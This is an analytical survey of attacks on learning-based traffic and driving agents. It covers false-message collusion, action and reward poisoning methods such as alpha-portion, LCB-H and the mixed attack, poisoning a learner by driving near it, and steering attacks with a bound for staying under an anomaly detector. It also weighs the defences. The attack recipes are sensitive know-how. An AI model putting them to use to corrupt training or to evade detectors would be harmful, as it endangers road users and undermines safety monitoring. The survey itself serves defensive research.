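An attacker may send false messages to get a faster journey. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated 493 vehicles on Monaco's road network in SUMO, with 30 junctions whose signals had learned to control traffic together. The signals counted approaching vehicles from the messages those vehicles sent. Thirty vehicles colluded, and each could claim to be up to ten vehicles, or none.

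The colluders used PPO to learn when to exaggerate. They shared part of their network and exchanged information near junctions, because two colluders compete when they want green lights in different directions. Their average waiting time fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while everyone else's rose from 25.3 to 40.9. The harm to others varied a lot between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.6 seconds.

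Colluders could get most of the benefit without learning. Those that always claimed to be ten vehicles waited 2.0 seconds on average. The average gain per colluder shrank as more joined, which might limit how far collusion would spread. Qu and colleagues recommend updating the signals' policy often, because colluders need many episodes to learn it, but frequent updates would do little against a car that always tells the same lie. They also recommend real-time anomaly detection and stricter vehicle certification.

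### Outvoting the liars

In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) developed a certified defence that works whatever the false messages contain, provided that fewer than half of the messages received are false.

In training, the policy learns to act on its own observations plus k randomly chosen messages. On the road, it computes an action for every possible group of k messages and takes the most common action, or the median if the action is a continuous quantity such as acceleration. If there are too many groups, it can use a random sample, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

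Suppose A receives six messages, which form 15 pairs. If one message is false, it appears in 5 pairs and the other 10 are clean, so A brakes if all the clean pairs recommend braking. If two messages are false, 9 pairs contain at least one of them and only 6 are clean, so the pairs with false messages could outvote the clean ones. If A uses single messages instead of pairs, the clean votes are back in the majority, 4 to 2.

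For continuous actions, the condition is exactly that more than half of the groups are clean:

C(n − f, k) > ½ × C(n, k),

where n is the number of messages, f the number of false ones, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two liars among six, pairs fail this test and single messages pass.

For discrete actions, the winning action needs more votes than there are groups containing a false message. With two liars, nine of the 15 pairs contain a false message, so the winner needs at least 10 votes. Pairs can still reach that total, but at least four of the votes must come from pairs that contain a false message, so the certificate depends on the liars failing to sway them. With single messages, three votes out of six are enough, and the four honest cars can supply them if they agree. To be protected whatever the liars send, a car must therefore use single messages here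 too.

Smaller groups make the defence stronger but give each decision less information. Sun and colleagues used groups of two in two simulated tasks, one with nine agents collecting food and one with ten managing stock. One or two agents sending false messages barely reduced the victim's reward. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, the defence still beat the alternatives. Adversarial training did no better than no defence. Against a strong attacker, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that did not communicate.

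The certificate guarantees that a discrete action will be one that some clean group recommends, and that a continuous action will lie between the lowest and highest values that clean groups recommend. Sun and colleagues give the example that 45 mph should be safe if honest messages suggest 40 or 50. For steering, a value within the range may be unsafe. If some clean groups recommend passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median could send the vehicle straight at it.

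### Few liars, independent witnesses

The defence relies on honest messages overlapping in content, but a message is most valuable when only one car can see the danger. If B alone sees a pedestrian behind a lorry, its message appears in only 5 of 15 pairs, or 1 of 6 single votes, so the vote would suppress its warning as if it were a lie. Cars could treat warnings to brake differently from other messages, but a liar could then stop traffic whenever it chose by sending false warnings.

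The number of false messages a car can tolerate also depends on how many cars are nearby. A car that hears from only two others cannot tolerate any, because one false message would be half of what it receives. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) criticises defences that assume only a limited number of corrupted channels, and instead trains agents to have guaranteed lower bounds.

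One vehicle might carry several certificates and pass as several vehicles, as Qu and colleagues point out, so the number of messages can exceed the number of cars. If A has five honest neighbours and a sixth that poses as ten cars, 10 of the 15 messages A receives are false and the vote favours the attacker. Five false identities would be enough to break the guarantee. Message signing shows which certificate produced a message, but not whether two certificates belong to the same car.

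Honest cars may also make the same error. They may all miss the same object if they run the same perception software, or all receive the same wrong speed if they rely on one server, as in the Nashville road test. A vote among such cars would count one error many times.

Identifying the vehicles that send false messages would avoid some of these problems, but it is difficult. *SafeCoop* (2025) tests this in 32 CARLA scenarios, with cars that each use a multimodal language model to drive and communicate. Its best F1 score for detecting corrupted channels, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 67%. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the system would miss about a third of the corrupted channels, and about a third of its alarms would be false.

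### Hidden Byzantine agents

Filtering messages cannot help if a compromised car sends accurate messages but does not take its assigned action. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) considers a central planner that repeatedly assigns an action to every agent. An unknown, fixed group of agents is Byzantine, meaning that they appear to work normally but may act against the team. They see the whole plan and can replace their own actions before any agent acts. The planner sees the state, its plan and the reward, but not which agents are compromised or what they did. Replacing actions in this way resembles action poisoning, which aims to corrupt what the agents learn.

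The planner wants a policy that does well against the worst that the hidden group could do. Sun and Wang measure how far it falls short, added up over all episodes, as

security regret = return regret + response gap.

Suppose the best policy guarantees a return of 8 however the hidden group behaves. The planner's current policy also earns 8, but would earn only 3 if the group behaved in the most damaging way. The return regret is 0 (8 − 8) and the response gap is 5 (8 − 3), so the security regret, which is their sum, is 5. The planner can calculate the return regret from its records, but not the response gap.

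Sun and Wang prove that no learning method can avoid this. In an invented example that illustrates the idea, a planner can send car A along either of two routes and knows that car B is compromised. In one possible world, B could cause a crash only on the first route, and in the other, only on the second. If B behaves safely in every episode, both worlds produce identical records, so the planner cannot learn which route is safe. A long record of safe driving therefore does not prove that a fleet is secure. In the theorem, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the expected security regret is at least half the number of episodes in at least one of the two worlds.

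If the hidden group does its worst in every episode, the response gap disappears and learning becomes possible. Sun and Wang give a method whose expected security regret, leaving out constants and logarithms, is at most

H²S√(AK) + expected response gap,

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and K the number of episodes. The first term grows more slowly than K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks. It can still be large, because six cars with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions, and a realistic road has an enormous number of states. The method also assumes a planning step that may be too slow to compute, and it comes with no experiments. Cars that make their own decisions from partial observations fall outside the theory, which covers only a central planner that sees the full state.

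## How does action poisoning work, and what are its limits?

Action poisoning works because the attacker replaces the learner's chosen action with another, and the learner attributes the consequences to the action it chose. By controlling what follows every other choice, the attacker can make the action it wants the learner to choose look best. Researchers first developed the theory of the attack for a much simpler problem than driving.

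### One repeated choice

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies learners that repeatedly pick one of several options, called arms, and receive a random reward. Each choice has no effect on the rewards available in later rounds. The attacker wants the learner to settle on a target arm. If the attacker knows the average rewards, it leaves the target arm alone and replaces every other choice with the worst arm. Every other arm then appears to have the same average reward as the worst one, so the target looks best unless it is the worst arm itself.

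An attacker that does not know the arms' average rewards has to find the worst arm during the attack. Its advantage over the learner is that it knows which arm actually produced each reward. For every arm, it calculates a lower confidence bound, which is the average reward so far minus a margin for uncertainty, and it swaps in the arm with the lowest bound. The margin is wide for arms with little data, so the attacker tries those too. It drops an arm once it has enough data to tell that another is worse.

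Against UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, the number of swaps grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million would roughly double it. In a simulation with ten arms and 10 million rounds, the attacked learner chose the target arm very often, even though its average reward was 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the best arm, and only one arm had a lower average. Liu and Lai also proved that when the target is the worst arm, no attack can get the same result with only logarithmic growth in swaps.

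### The alpha-portion attack

A driving action also affects what happens later. Braking may earn little reward now but prevent a crash three seconds later. In their 2021 work on reinforcement learning, Liu and Lai therefore judge an action by its value under the target policy. This value is the total reward expected if the agent takes that action and then follows the target policy until the episode ends. The worst action in a state is the one with the lowest value.

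One attack swaps the best action and the target action whenever the agent chooses either. The target policy then looks optimal, so the agent learns it. But the attacker has to make a swap every time the agent chooses the target action, which a trained agent does almost always. The agent also keeps earning its normal reward during training, because the attacker replaces its bad choices with good actions.

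The alpha-portion attack leaves the target action alone. When the agent chooses anything else, the attacker executes

- the target action with probability 1 − α, or
- the worst action with probability α.

Any other choice therefore appears to be worth

(1 − α) × value of the target action + α × value of the worst action.

Suppose the target action is worth 6, the worst action 2 and the best action 9. With α = 0.25, every action except the target, including the best one, appears to be worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. With α = 1, those actions all appear to be worth 2. The target looks best in both cases. Liu and Lai prove this for whole episodes by starting at the last step and working backwards.

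The number of swaps depends on how fast the agent learns. Its regret is the total reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start. Under attack the target policy looks like the best one, so each departure from it adds at least αΔ to the agent's apparent regret, where Δ is the smallest gap between the target action and the worst action in any state. If R(T) is an upper limit on the regret over T steps, then

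expected attack cost ≤ expected attack loss ≤ R(T) / (αΔ).

With α = 1, Δ = 0.5 and a regret limit of √T, an attack on a million training steps needs at most 2,000 swaps, or 0.2% of steps. Over 100 million steps, it needs at most 20,000, or 0.02%. The maximum is lower for an algorithm with lower regret, so an attacker needs fewer swaps to corrupt an agent that learns more efficiently.

The attack requires Δ to be positive, meaning every state must have an action worse than the target. An attacker who knows the environment would set α to 1.

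### LCB-H: finding a bad action by trial

In LCB-H, the black-box version, the attacker knows only the target policy and the states, actions and rewards it observes. In episodes of H steps, the attack proceeds as follows.

1. If the agent chooses the target action, the attacker does nothing.
2. If the agent chooses another action, the attacker executes the target action with probability 1 − 1/H. Otherwise it executes the non-target action with the lowest lower confidence bound in that state.
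3. After the episode, the attacker uses the rewards to update its estimates of the executed actions' values, and recalculates their bounds.

The bound has the form

lower bound = estimated value − w / √N,

where N is the number of times the attacker has seen the action executed in that state and at that step of the episode. The factor w is larger when more of the episode remains. Take w = 10, and suppose that hard braking has an estimated value of 4 after 100 trials and swerving has 5 after four trials. The bounds are 4 − 1 = 3 and 5 − 5 = 0, so the attacker tries swerving. If swerving still has an estimated value of 5 after 100 trials, its bound is 4 and the attacker returns to hard braking.

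When the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker usually executes the target action instead of a bad one, because it needs to learn what an action is worth when the agent follows the target policy afterwards. It can learn this only from episodes that continue in this way, and an untrained agent would rarely complete one if the attacker executed a bad action at every departure. With H = 10, even if the agent never chooses a target action, about 35% of episodes (0.9¹⁰) still consist entirely of executed target actions.

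This makes the punishment weaker, because other choices now look worse by only 1/H of the gap. The upper limit on attack cost is correspondingly higher. Leaving out a smaller regret term, it is

H × R(T) / Δ + 307 × S × A × H⁴ × ln(2SAT/p) / Δ²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and p sets the accepted probability that the limit fails. The second term is the cost of searching for the worst action. R(T) must now limit the regret in a changing environment, because the attacker's choice of worst action changes as it learns.

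Liu and Lai tested LCB-H over 10 billion steps on a simulated ring of ten states with five possible moves. Even with the largest gap that the rewards allow, the search term is more than 11 billion swaps, so the formula guarantees nothing for a run of that length. The attacker did much better in the tests. Against three learning algorithms, the number of swaps grew roughly with the logarithm of training time and was close to the number made by an attacker who knew the environment and also used α = 1/H.

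### Success without efficiency

In their 2023 work on several learners, Liu and Lai call an attack successful if its loss grows more slowly than training time, and efficient if both its loss and its cost do. An attack that swaps the best and target actions is successful but not efficient.

In the merge table, no action poisoner can efficiently teach both cars to go. If both go, they crash and score −20, and no outcome is worse than that. The attacker can therefore make yielding look as bad as going, but no worse.

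The attacker has to make going look better instead. When both cars choose Go, the attacker can sometimes make B yield, which earns 10. To raise the average from −20 to −19, it must do this in at least one merge out of 30, since (29 × −20 + 10) / 30 = −19. It would need over 33,000 swaps in the first million merges and as many in every million after that. The cars would also crash in 29 of 30 merges, which a developer would almost certainly notice. Teaching both cars to wait takes fewer swaps and is much less conspicuous.

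Liu and Lai's proof uses a similar game. Two agents each earn 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect, and the attacker wants both to defect. To make defecting look better than the alternatives by ε, the attacker must alter at least a fraction ε of the steps in which both agents already defect.

### More cars, weaker punishment

When several agents are learning, Liu and Lai's action-only attack requires every state to have a joint action that is worse for every agent than the target, the joint action the attacker wants them to learn. In traffic, a joint action that causes a pile-up will often meet this condition. The condition fails if the target is already the worst outcome for even one car, so an attacker cannot use this method to teach a car to do the greatest possible harm to itself while the others drive normally.

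The chance of punishment depends on how many agents depart from the target. The attacker executes the target joint action with probability

½ + ½ × share of agents that chose their target action,

and the bad joint action otherwise. If one car out of six departs, the bad outcome follows in only one case out of 12. The individual car receives a fainter signal than it would in a pair, where the chance is one in four. The upper limit on attack cost grows with the cube of the number of agents, and is 27 times as high for six cars as for two if nothing else changes.

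That limit also requires the smallest gap between the target and the bad joint action at each step to be at least as large as the sum of the largest gaps at all later steps. In a ten-step episode, the gap at the first step must be at least 256 times the gap at the last. A ten-second merge at ten steps per second has 100 steps and could not realistically meet this condition. Liu and Lai do not need the condition to prove that the target policy becomes an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by departing from it alone. The attack may therefore still work on a long drive, but without a useful limit on how much manipulation it requires.

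### Why changing only the rewards can also fail

An attacker who can report any number as a reward can always make the target policy look best, but extreme numbers are easy to notice. If the false rewards must stay within the normal range, some target policies require too much tampering.

Liu and Lai demonstrate this with an episode of two steps, in which all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The target action earns 0.2 at the first step and usually leads to a poor state, where the target action earns 0.1. Other actions usually lead to a good state, where it earns 0.9. "Usually" means 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% go to the other state. Following the target throughout is worth

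0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38.

The attacker can cut the first reward for any non-target action to 0, but the agent can still expect 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 from taking it, because false rewards do not change where the action leads. The attacker would have to alter the rewards for the target actions too, and keep doing so for as long as the agents train.

Liu and Lai give a condition under which reward-only attacks are efficient. When several steps remain, all rewards must be close together compared with what the target earns. Driving rewards that include a large crash penalty would generally not meet this condition. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises when reward poisoning is possible in linear models.

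Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) had already found both limits for a single learner in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. They describe action-only attacks as infeasible when rewards have a fixed range, but their theorem proves only that some targets are out of reach if the attacker leaves target actions alone. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the 2021 guarantee for LCB-H, which excludes such targets by assumption.

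### The mixed attack

Poisoning both actions and rewards removes most of these limits. When an agent chooses its target action, the attacker changes nothing. Otherwise, the attacker replaces the agent's choice with the target action and reports the lowest possible reward.

Suppose again that the attacker wants both cars to go, and that the lowest reward in the simulator is −30, for hitting a pedestrian. If a car chooses Yield, the attacker makes it go and reports a reward of −30. Both cars therefore go and crash in every merge, but a car that chose Go receives the true reward for the crash, −20. Go looks better than Yield by 10 whatever the other car chooses. Once both cars always choose Go, the attacker no longer needs to change anything.

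The method also works over many steps because the agents execute the target actions whatever they choose. Their choices no longer affect the next state, so they can compare actions by immediate reward alone. The exception would be if −20 were the lowest possible reward, since going and yielding would then be tied again. Liu and Lai rule this out by assuming that the target always earns more than the minimum.

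The attacker must know the target policy and see the states and actions, but need not know the environment or the learning algorithm. The upper bound on how much the attacker must manipulate grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than its cube. For a single learner, Rangi and colleagues show that the manipulation required grows with the square root of the number of episodes. They also show that no attack can succeed with less against every learning algorithm, because at least one existing robust algorithm would resist it.

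In simulations of the two-step game over 10 million episodes, the mixed attack's cost and loss grew more slowly than training time, while those of both single-channel attacks grew in proportion to it. When Liu and Lai chose a target that met the conditions for single-channel attacks, all three attacks were efficient.

The mixed attack needs access to both actions and rewards. It also lacks one advantage of action poisoning alone, which leaves every reward genuine. A developer could find the false rewards by recalculating rewards from the recorded states.

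An attacker who knows its goal but not which policy achieves it can search for that policy first. During the search, Liu and Lai's attacker chooses every agent's actions and reports a reward of 1 at every step, so the agents learn nothing useful. If training lasts K episodes, the search takes K^(2/3) of them, or 10,000 out of a million. Anyone who looked at the training curves would notice thousands of episodes with identical rewards.

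### Poisoning a learner by driving near it

Implicit poisoning needs no access to the training software, because the attacker only has to control an agent that the victim learns alongside. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes a small game that is easy to restate as a traffic merge. The attacker controls car B, which leaves a gap either in front of itself or behind. Car A, the victim, earns 1 for choosing the gap that B leaves, 0 for choosing the other, and r for waiting. B normally leaves the gap behind it, so A learns to merge there.

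Now the attacker has B pick a gap at random, and each gap earns A 0.5 on average. If r is 0.6, A learns to wait. If r is 0.4, nothing B does can teach A to wait, because at least one gap always earns 0.5 or more. An attacker who could change rewards would only have to raise r above 1.

In general, the attacker looks for the smallest change to B's normal behaviour that makes the target policy the best response for A by a set margin. The paper proves that even deciding whether such a behaviour exists is NP-hard. The paper's attack cost measures how far B departs from its normal policy, so it can't be compared with a count of swapped actions. B must also keep up this behaviour throughout A's training, whereas an efficient action poisoner intervenes less and less.

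The attack worked in several simulations. In one, two agents moved along a line, and the attacker's agent used a neural network to learn how to make the other stop a certain distance from its goal. The learned behaviour was more effective than random or simple hand-written behaviour. In two smaller simulations, the attack became harder as the researchers reduced the attacker's influence over its own agent.

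### From tables to steering

Most of the guarantees assume a small, finite set of states and actions. This is true of Liu and Lai's results from 2021 and 2023, those of Rangi and colleagues, and the theory of implicit poisoning. LCB-H, for example, keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. A steering command can take any value in a range, so the attacker would almost never see the same action twice, and its confidence bounds would not tighten. The analyses also assume that agents observe the full state. The limits on how much manipulation an attack needs assume a limit on the learner's regret, which neural-network learners such as PPO generally lack.

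Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to continuous control by a single agent in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker accepts any action within a set distance of the target and replaces the rest. To find a bad replacement, it repeatedly divides the range of actions in half and follows the half with the lower confidence bound. It divides further only where it has enough data, so it searches the worst part of the range most finely. The attack requires the best policy within the accepted distance to be better than the worst alternative in every state.

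In a simulation of a slider on a rail, the attacked agents chose an acceptable action in about 99% of test states. For a simulated vehicle on a plane, they did so in about 99% of states with one learning algorithm but only 71% to 73% with DDPG, the single-agent method behind MADDPG. The definition of "acceptable" was also fairly loose in the vehicle test. Each control ran from −1 to 1, and the permitted distance was 0.31. If a control were a steering angle between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right, an error of 9 degrees would count as a match.

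The attacker also has to divide the states into regions. Luo and colleagues used 81 regions for the vehicle, whose state consisted of two numbers, each split into nine ranges. With the same split, a car with 26 inputs, like the one in the CARRL experiments, would need more than 10²⁴ regions. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a training-time attack that does not change rewards and succeeded more than 92% of the time on simulated robots with continuous actions, but it is designed to plant a backdoor. For cars that steer continuously among other learners, the evidence has to come from experiments such as those of An and colleagues in MetaDrive.

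## What has action poisoning done to driving agents, and what could stop it?

An and colleagues had one car drive badly throughout the training of the cars around it. In most of their simulated runs, fewer cars reached their destinations. No later study seems to have repeated the attack, and the published figures don't show how much of the harm came from the other cars learning badly.

### One poisoned car among 20 to 40

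The experiments used three MetaDrive maps: an intersection without traffic lights that started with 30 cars, a roundabout that started with 40, and a bottleneck that started with 20, where the road narrows and cars have to take turns. Cars earned 10 points for reaching their destination, lost 10 for crashing or leaving the road, and earned small rewards for safe driving and speed.

The attacker controlled the steering and acceleration of one car, each a number from −1 to 1. Whenever more than four other cars were within 10 metres, the attacker replaced the car's chosen action in one of three ways:

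- **Opposite action.** The attacker averages the neighbours' actions and reverses the signs. If the neighbours steer at 0.2 and accelerate at 0.5 on average, the poisoned car steers at −0.2 and brakes at 0.5.
- **Human-like disruption.** The car imitates an angry or careless driver, with actions that depend on the angle θ between its own direction of travel and its neighbours'. An and colleagues describe it as steering more when the cars move differently. Their formula makes steering proportional to cos θ, which is at its largest when they move the same way.
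- **Random action.** The attacker picks each number from 500 evenly spaced values.

The idea comes from Reynolds' rules, a 1987 model of flocking in which each bird avoids crowding its neighbours but stays near them, and matches their speed and direction. An and colleagues expected a car that broke these rules to disturb the whole group.

The action swaps that Liu and Lai analysed teach the learner a target policy and become rarer as it learns. An and colleagues' attacker has no target policy and replaces the car's action regardless of what the car chose, so the swaps continue as long as traffic is dense. Their attack is therefore not efficient in Liu and Lai's sense, although it affects only one car in 20 to 40.

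The victims used CoPO, MFPO or a modified IPPO. MFPO is a version of IPPO whose critic also receives averaged information about nearby cars. In the modified IPPO, each car learns from its own reward and those of all cars within a certain radius. An and colleagues left out ordinary IPPO because they believed the attack would not affect it.

The table shows the proportion of cars that reached their destinations at the end of training, after a million steps for CoPO and IPPO and 800,000 for MFPO.

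| Algorithm and map | No attack | Random | Opposite | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPO, intersection | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| CoPO, roundabout | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| CoPO, bottleneck | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Modified IPPO, intersection | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Modified IPPO, roundabout | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Modified IPPO, bottleneck | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
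| MFPO, intersection | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| MFPO, roundabout | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| MFPO, bottleneck | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

CoPO suffered most, and human-like disruption harmed it more than the other replacements did on every map. An and colleagues put the loss at the bottleneck at 97%, but their own figures give about 96%. The cars also failed in different ways. At the roundabout, human-like disruption raised the share of CoPO cars leaving the road from 8% to 54%, while crashes became slightly less common. At the intersection, opposite actions raised the crash rate from 21% to 46%. (The three outcomes in that last case add up to 111%, so either some cars count twice or one of the figures is wrong.)

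The same disruption did not harm the other two algorithms at the intersection, where modified IPPO's success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.70. At the bottleneck, modified IPPO's success rate could hardly fall, because only 5% of its cars succeeded without an attack. An and colleagues point out that its success rate peaked higher during training without an attack, but the peak of a single noisy curve is weak evidence.

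### The bottleneck figures

Other researchers have trained these algorithms on the same three maps without an attacker, and their results make the bottleneck figures look odd. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced CoPO in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* and trained each algorithm eight times. At the bottleneck, IPPO had a success rate of 72%, MFPO 67% and CoPO 80%. *COIN* (2026) trained each algorithm eight more times and got 71%, 67% and 71%.

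Peng and colleagues also tested a version of IPPO that learns only from the neighbourhood's average reward. This appears to be the modified IPPO that An and colleagues attacked. It succeeded 67% of the time at the intersection and 66% at the roundabout, reasonably close to the 66% and 60% that An and colleagues reported without an attack. At the bottleneck, it succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 5% in An and colleagues' tests without an attack.

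An and colleagues report 12 results for the bottleneck map, three of them without an attack. Only the unattacked CoPO run, the baseline for their largest measured effect, is above 20%. All three attacked CoPO runs did badly, so the attack probably contributed. But the other two unattacked results were also no higher than 20%, so training on this map evidently often failed in their set-up even without an attack.

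The CoPO results for the other two maps are more convincing. Human-like disruption cut success by 36 percentage points on each, far more than the spread of about four points that Peng and colleagues report for unattacked CoPO on those maps. Because An and colleagues give a single figure for each condition and mention no repeated runs, a difference as small as modified IPPO's rise from 0.66 to 0.70 could easily be chance.

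### Bad learning or a blocked road?

The success rates come from the training runs, apparently with the poisoned car still in traffic. A drop in them could therefore mean that the other cars learned to drive badly, that they learned well enough but couldn't get past a car that kept swerving, or both.

In Peng and colleagues' version of these maps, a crashed car stays where it is for two seconds, and any car that hits it also fails. A poisoned car that crashes where the road is narrowest can therefore make several others fail, however well they drive. The attack may also reinforce itself there, because a queue puts more cars within 10 metres and so triggers more swaps.

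Researchers could separate the two kinds of harm by freezing the policies and testing them with and without the poisoned car. For example, cleanly trained cars might succeed 66% of the time in normal traffic and 20% with a poisoned car present. If cars trained under attack succeeded 60% of the time once the poisoned car was removed, obstruction would explain most of the harm. If they succeeded only 10% of the time, the attack would have damaged the policy itself. An and colleagues describe no such test.

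Peng and colleagues tested a small part of this. They took policies trained without interference and replaced a quarter of the cars with rule-based drivers that were absent from training. CoPO's success rate fell from 80% to 75% at the bottleneck and hardly changed at the intersection. Ordinary IPPO was less robust, and its success rate fell from 83% to 44% on a map with tollgates. The rule-based drivers were not hostile, so the experiment is weak evidence of how CoPO would handle a car that swerves on purpose. But it does show that a trained CoPO policy is not unusually sensitive to unfamiliar drivers, which makes it slightly more likely that CoPO's heavy losses under attack came from disrupted learning.

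Even then, the damage might not last. A million steps is only about 55 hours of simulated traffic, and after such a short run, an attack that merely slows learning would look the same as one that leads to a permanently worse policy. Training for another million steps without the attacker would show which had happened. The Gigaflow policy learned to drive well among some deliberately reckless drivers, after far more experience. But those drivers executed the actions they chose, so the learner's records of their actions were accurate.

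### Why attention to neighbours may make CoPO more exposed

Because CoPO counts neighbours' rewards, a crash by one car lowers the reward of every car nearby.

Suppose car B's neighbourhood contains five cars, including B itself, and each normally earns 1 per step. With the mixing angle φ at 45°, B's combined reward is 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 1 = 1.41. If the poisoned car, M, crashes and receives −10, the neighbourhood average becomes (4 − 10) / 5 = −1.2, and B's combined reward drops to 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 1.2, about −0.14. A car that counted only its own reward would still have earned 1. The training program therefore makes B's action less likely in similar situations, even though B did nothing wrong.

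This can't be the whole explanation. Modified IPPO uses only the neighbourhood average, so the same crash would cut B's reward from 1 to −1.2, an even larger drop. Yet under human-like disruption at the intersection, CoPO lost 36 points while modified IPPO lost none.

CoPO also adjusts φ during training, and An and colleagues suggest that the attack may disturb this adjustment. Results from Peng and colleagues make it less plausible that this explains all of the damage. With φ held close to 0°, unattacked cars succeeded 70% of the time at the intersection and 71% at the bottleneck. Learning from the neighbourhood reward alone (φ = 90°) gave 67% and 72%. A poor choice of φ in that range would therefore lower the success rate by perhaps 12 points, far less than CoPO lost. To cause the full loss, the attack would have to push φ below 0°, where cars gain from each other's losses, or do damage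 in some other way. The training program already calculates φ, so plotting it with and without an attack would be an easy test.

Attacking ordinary IPPO, which doesn't use neighbours' rewards or states, would also help. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that using this information is what makes cars vulnerable.

### Is the attacker really black-box?

An and colleagues call the attack black-box, but the information it requires depends on the replacement action. Reversing the neighbours' average action requires their steering and acceleration values at every step. Human-like disruption requires their velocities, which a car's own sensors could estimate, and random actions require only a count of nearby cars. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* treats access to agents' actions as a demanding assumption for a deployed system.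 The assumption is easier to meet during training, since an attacker who can overwrite one car's actions can probably read the others' as well.

The attacker's extra knowledge did not consistently make the attack more harmful. Opposite actions did more harm than random ones in seven of the nine combinations of algorithm and map, and human-like disruption did so in five, but several of these differences are tiny. Gaining that knowledge is easier for an attacker than replacing a car's actions inside the developer's training software for an entire run.

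### Hiding the attack in exploration

*Model and Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper on cooperative learners in general, describes attacks that are harder to notice than a car braking at half power while everyone around it accelerates. Learning agents explore by regularly trying actions they don't expect to be best, because otherwise they would never discover better ones. The attacker interferes with this sampling, within a budget small enough that the other agents cannot tell the interference from ordinary exploration.

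In a hypothetical example, car A takes a random action in 10% of steps. The attacker leaves that percentage unchanged but ensures that none of the random actions accelerates A into a 15-metre gap. A still appears to explore normally, but it never learns that such a gap is safe.

Wu and colleagues derived two attacks of this kind by modelling how a change in sampling affects the stored experience and then the team's performance. They report that both significantly undermined the learners. They also argue that run-time attacks may make agents look more fragile than they are, because the agents never had a chance to adapt. A learner attacked during training can adjust to the poisoned experience. The cars in An and colleagues' experiment had that chance, which might explain some of the cases where the attack had no effect.

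### Attacks on the steering of a finished policy

Researchers have tested defences more thoroughly against actuation attacks. *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) studies a single car on a simulated freeway in CARLA, which travels at 16 metres per second and has to overtake six slower cars. The attacker is a second learned policy that tries to cause a side collision. It adds an error δ, no larger than a budget ε, to the car's steering adjustment, and training penalises it for interfering except when the car is nearly alongside another.

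The car smooths its steering at each step:

new command = 0.1 × (adjustment + δ) + 0.9 × previous command.

An attacker with ε = 1 can therefore shift the command by only 0.1 in one step, on a scale where 1 is full steering. But the shifts build up if the attacker keeps δ at 1 and the car doesn't correct. The added steering after n steps is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.41 after five steps and 0.65 after ten steps, or one second.

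An end-to-end agent uses one network to turn images into commands. With ε = 1 and a camera view of the road, the attacker cut such an agent's driving reward by 84%. The effect changed sharply between ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.75, so this agent seems to tolerate small errors up to some threshold. In an earlier version of the experiment, Wu and colleagues found that successful attacks took an average of 0.87 seconds against the end-to-end agent and 1.14 seconds against a modular one, which plans a path and uses a conventional feedback controller to follow it. Both times are shorter than the 1.25 seconds they give as the best human reaction time in complex conditions, so a safety driver could not be expected to intervene in time.

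In the earlier study, the modular agent was more resilient because its controller measures the distance from the planned path and steers back at once. The 2025 results are more mixed. The modular agent handled small disturbances very well but became highly vulnerable when the attack budget was large. The end-to-end agent drove less precisely in normal conditions but withstood strong attacks better. A third design, whose network receives eight calculated quantities such as speed and deviation from the path, was stable until the budget passed a threshold, then deteriorated quickly.

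### The Path Correction System

Wu and colleagues first tried adversarial training, in which they trained the end-to-end agent further under attack. This made it more robust but worse at normal driving. They then used a progressive neural network, which keeps the original network for normal driving and adds a second one for attacks. It preserved the agent's normal driving ability, but the developer still had to know the attacker's strategy in advance.

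The Path Correction System, designed by Wu and colleagues in 2025, combines the strengths of the modular and learned agents. The feedback controller steers as usual. A detector uses a model of the car's motion to identify abnormal deviations, and when it finds one, it switches on a learned policy that was trained under attack and adds its own correction. The learned policy stays off in normal driving, so it can't make the car less precise. Wu and colleagues report that the system reduced deviation from the planned path by up to 78% under attack.

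That figure measures distance from a path. A car that strays less will usually have fewer collisions, but how many fewer depends on how close the next car is. The test scenario also had one automated car among scripted traffic, so it does not show how other learning cars would react to the corrections.

Much depends on the detector. Wu and colleagues describe a common type that compares the predicted motion with the measured motion, adds up the squared errors and raises an alarm when their average exceeds a threshold τ. An attacker who falsifies the measured motion stays hidden as long as

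|δ| ≤ √(τ × number of steps − squared errors so far).

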